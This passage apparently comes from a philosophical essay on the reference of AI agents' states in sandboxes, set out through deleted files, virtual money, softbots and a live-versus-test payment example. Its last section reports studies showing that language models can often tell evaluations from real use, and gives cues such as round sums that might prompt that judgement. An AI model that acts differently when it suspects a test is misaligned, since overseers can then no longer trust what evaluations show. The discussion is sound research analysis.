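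A robot that takes instructions in words is the opposite case from the hand controller. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) studied vision-language-action models trained in simulation, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the word "cube" in such a model may refer to physical cubes even during training, when the only cubes present are simulated. That doesn't help the robot find a cube. The study found that the models did better in the real world mainly when training had varied the position of the camera and the height of the table, so a model trained without that variation could still reach for a real cube in the wrong place.

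## Files, accounts and test copies

A simulated cube stands in for a solid one, so it was hard to say whether the hand controller's states were about the simulated cube or the solid one. Many things in a software sandbox, such as files, don't stand in for anything, so an agent that deletes a file there deletes an actual file.

On a Unix system, a directory is a list that pairs each file name with a number, which identifies a record of where the file's data are on the disk. Deleting draft.txt removes a line from this list. If the file has no other name and no program has it open, the system marks its space as free. But a file can have two names. If the same file is also listed as final.txt, an agent that deletes draft.txt and concludes that the text is gone is wrong. We can say that the agent is mistaken about something outside itself without choosing between digitalism and fictionalism.

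Operators often copy files into a sandbox. A copy of draft.txt is as much a file as the original, but it is a different file. An agent that deletes the copy has therefore deleted a file, but it can wrongly believe that it has deleted the one its user cares about.

Grabarczyk points out that we don't call web browsers virtual, because they were digital from the start and don't replace anything. Folders are a less clear case. In *The Physical and Social Reality of Virtual Worlds*, Brey (2014) counts a desktop folder as a virtual object, since it looks like a cardboard one and people can open it, label it and put documents in it. But an agent that types commands never sees the icon, and people don't consider a computer folder defective for not being cardboard.

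Harnad's comparison with a simulated furnace doesn't work well for files either. A simulated furnace doesn't heat the room, but a program that tries to open a deleted file does fail. Harnad could still say that the text in the file means something only to its readers. But the agent's belief that the file is gone is about the file, not the meaning of its text.

### Calculators, kittens and paperweights

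Things that existed before computers are harder to classify. Chalmers says that a virtual calculator is a calculator and a virtual library is a library, but a virtual kitten is not a kitten. He uses a test from his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*, which says that a simulated X is an X if being an X depends only on a system's abstract causal organization. This organization is the pattern of which states cause which others, whatever the states are made of. A good simulation reproduces it, along with anything that depends only on it. If pressing 7, +, 5 and = produces 12, and other sums work too, the device is adding, whether it is made of gears or software. The right organization isn't enough to make something a kitten, because a kitten has to be an animal.

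Virtual worlds also have users with minds, so Chalmers widens the test to cover kinds of things that depend only on causal organization and mental states. Under the wider test, virtual actions count as actions and virtual philosophers count as philosophers, if the relevant mental states are present. The test therefore doesn't settle whether an artificial agent without mental states acts.

Juul objects that virtual calculators, like all virtual objects, can't do everything their physical counterparts can, such as hold down a stack of paper, open a bottle or spread marmalade on toast. He accepts that calculators are an easy case, because programmers can readily implement what people mainly want from them. Holding down paper isn't part of what makes something a calculator, so leaving it out doesn't undermine Chalmers's test.

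Leaving something out matters when the kind requires it. A mail service that accepts letters and never delivers them isn't a mail service, however good its interface. Chalmers allows for this by requiring the virtual version to simulate the details rather than be a mere façade. But his test doesn't determine which details a kind requires, or whether they all lie inside the device. Grabarczyk notes that a calculator needs only the right internal structure, whereas a computer's clock keeps in step with other clocks. If both are cut off from everything else, the calculator can still add, but the clock may show the wrong time even while running smoothly.

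Money depends on its surroundings even more. Brey uses John Searle's theory of institutions to argue that money can exist in a virtual world, although apples and screwdrivers can't. A screwdriver must be physically able to drive screws, but something can be money simply because people accept it as money, under a rule of the form "X counts as Y in context C", where X can be a coin or a number in a computer. However, Brey says that virtual money is real only if people can use it outside the game, by transferring it to a bank account or buying real things with it. Grabarczyk similarly contrasts Monopoly money, which isn't genuine although players can hold it, with a bank balance, which is genuine although nobody can hold it.

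According to Chalmers, Brey thinks that only institutional kinds have virtual versions that are the real thing. Chalmers agrees about most institutional kinds but says the same is true of some other kinds, since virtual calculators are calculators and virtual boredom is boredom. *Against virtual inflationism* takes a position between them, arguing that people can virtualize only what is social or inherently rule-based. The rules needn't be social, so calculators might qualify because they follow the rules of arithmetic. All three positions allow that software can make real payments, but a payment requires more than a program that adds and subtracts correctly.

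### Robots made of software

The idea that software can be a real environment for an agent goes back at least to the early 1990s. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that AI research should be based on mobile robots. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), he based a new approach to AI on situatedness and embodiment, meaning that a system should deal directly with its surroundings and have a body.

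In *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni (1993) replied that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, even for people who want to study complete agents in real-world environments. He proposed operating systems and databases as such environments and called the agents in them softbots, short for software robots. Softbot experiments were cheaper than robot experiments and needed less specialized skill. They also let researchers study questions such as how to plan with incomplete information, or how to mix planning with action, without dealing with the mechanics of seeing and moving.

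His group at the University of Washington built a softbot for Unix. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a later version that worked across the internet. Instead of arms, it had programs for transferring files, logging in to distant machines and sending mail. Its sensors included archie and gopher, two early tools for finding files and documents online.

Etzioni was mainly arguing about how to do research, and an environment can be convenient for research without giving an agent's states anything to be about. But the softbot's environment also gave its states something to be about, because its actions had effects that nobody had to imagine. If it sent a message to a colleague, there was a colleague to read it, and if it moved a file, other people's programs would find the file in the new place.

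Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, defend a more general claim. By embodiment they mean being present in physical space. They take the idea of grounding from Harnad, but think that a digital environment can supply it. They define intelligence as the possession of four capacities, and argue that none of them requires a body:

- Prediction doesn't even require grounding, since language models predict text from statistical patterns.
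- Motivation requires an agent to rank some states above others, and something outside the symbols has to supply the ranking.
- Understanding causes requires an agent to act and get feedback from an environment with consistent rules.
- Learning from experience requires a way to value outcomes and a way to reach better ones.

In one thought experiment, a language model on a server has to earn a set amount of money in a fixed time. It could sell code fixes or access to small programs, compare what each method earns, and do more of whatever works best. A human helps by transferring money and passing bot checks, but contributes no ideas.

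The conclusion depends heavily on Ma and Narayanan's definition of intelligence, as they acknowledge. Someone like Brooks could also point out that the agent relies on a human's body whenever it needs one. For our question, the more interesting gap is in their account of grounding. If a developer secretly replaced every customer and bank with a test program that followed the same rules, the agent would still get consistent feedback from something outside its symbols. It could still learn which method "earned" the most, though nobody had paid anyone. Ma and Narayanan say that a reward must be grounded in real-world utility, but in this case the agent couldn't tell that its reward wasn't.

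### The same hundred dollars twice

Imagine an agent that pays bills for Ana, who owes Ben 100 dollars. It tells a live payment service to move 100 dollars from Ana's account to Ben's. The service subtracts 100 from Ana's balance of 1,200 and adds it to Ben's balance of 300. It then replies that transfer 5581 is complete and that Ana has 1,100 dollars left.

Suppose a developer had instead connected the agent to a test copy of the service, with the same interface and starting figures. The agent sends the same instruction. The copy updates its own ledger and sends back the same reply, including the number 5581.

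| In dollars | Before | After the live transfer | After the test transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's balance, as the agent reads it | 1,200 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| What Ana can spend | 1,200 | 1,100 | 1,200 |
| What Ben can spend | 300 | 400 | 300 |
| What Ana owes Ben | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The agent is the same network in both cases, so its states have the same short-arm roles, and the matching replies put it in the same states. This explains why it marks the bill as settled both times. The long-arm roles differ because the agent's instruction changes what Ana and Ben own only in the live case. We need that difference to explain why Ben stops asking for his money after the live transfer but would keep asking after the test.

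In the computer Twin Earth case, it was plausible that both versions contained the same key, because the code and the count that replaced record 17 did everything the record had done, including letting the agent open the door. The same reasoning doesn't show that the live and test ledgers contain the same payment. The ledgers match only as far as the interface, and Ben can't spend the 400 dollars recorded for him in the test ledger.

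The result of Chalmers's test also depends on what we apply it to. If we apply it to the two ledgers alone, their abstract organization is the same, so both transfers should be payments. If we include Ana, Ben and their banks, the organization is different, and so are the mental states, since nobody accepts the test balance as money. The test gives the right answer if we apply it to everything that makes something a payment, but we have to know what that is beforehand. Juul's point about selective implementation applies here, because the developer has implemented the interface and left out the bank.

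The test transfer was a successful simulated payment, because the copy did what its developer wanted. It wasn't an actual payment, since Ana still owes Ben 100 dollars. It also wasn't a failed payment in the usual sense. A payment usually fails when a bank receives an instruction and refuses it, perhaps because the account is empty, but no bank received this instruction.

However, the agent may have been trying to pay Ben, in which case it failed. Brey discusses an online wedding where it is unclear whether the officiant has the authority to marry the couple. If the officiant doesn't, the couple have tried to marry and failed. A couple who say the same words at a rehearsal haven't failed, because they aren't trying to marry. An agent that knows it is using a test copy is in the same position.

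The agent did something real, whatever it was trying to do. Brey counts a virtual action as real if we describe it by its effects outside the virtual world, so killing a zombie in a game can be winning a tournament. Likewise, making the test transfer could be discovering a fault in the software. The deleted file doesn't need a fictionalist account, but the transfer, considered as a payment, is a good case for the fictionalism that Koch defends. In the test, Ben has his money because the ledger is in the state that makes this true in the test.

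### What the agent believes about the transfer

Suppose the agent is a language model that writes two notes after each transfer: "I have paid Ben 100 dollars" and "Transfer 5581 is complete." If its words mean what they mean in the human writing it learned from, the first note is true after the live transfer and false after the test. On the most natural reading, the second note means that a particular record is marked complete, so it is true both times, though about a different record each time.

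An agent without human language might make no mistake. If it learned by trial and error on test copies, it might have a state that tracks only the number in Ana's row, not money. That state would be accurate in both cases.

The test balances could also become money if thousands of agents lived in the copy for years and worked for one another in exchange for balances. They could end up using "dollar" for their own currency, like the agents who might come to call coins "keys". If the agents really did the work and accepted the balances, their institution would seem to be real. That would answer an objection Brey might raise, that money has to belong to a real institution and not a simulated one.

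The note "I have paid Ben" is false after the test only if the agent takes the copy for the live service. If the agent thinks it is in a test, the note may truthfully mean that it has paid Ben within the test. It therefore matters whether models can tell tests from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate a random test as more likely to be a test than a random real case 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for a human baseline. Gemini and the humans both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. Jord Nguyen and colleagues also reported in 2025 that simple probes could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal states of a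 Llama model.

No agent could do this with Ana's payment, because the inputs are identical. The models succeeded because, in practice, tests usually look different from real use. A state that separates tests from use might therefore respond to tidy names and round sums rather than to whether a bank is connected. The CoinRun agents similarly responded to the end of the level rather than to the coin.

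An agent with such a state could also make the opposite mistake. It might notice that 100 dollars is a suspiciously round sum, take the live service for a test, and send the money. Ben would still get paid, because the bank's rules don't depend on what the agent believes. Classifying the request as looking like a test would not be a mistake, since it did look like one, but believing that no money would move would be. That belief, formed from the same inputs, would have been true in the test copy, so its truth must depend on something beyond the interface.
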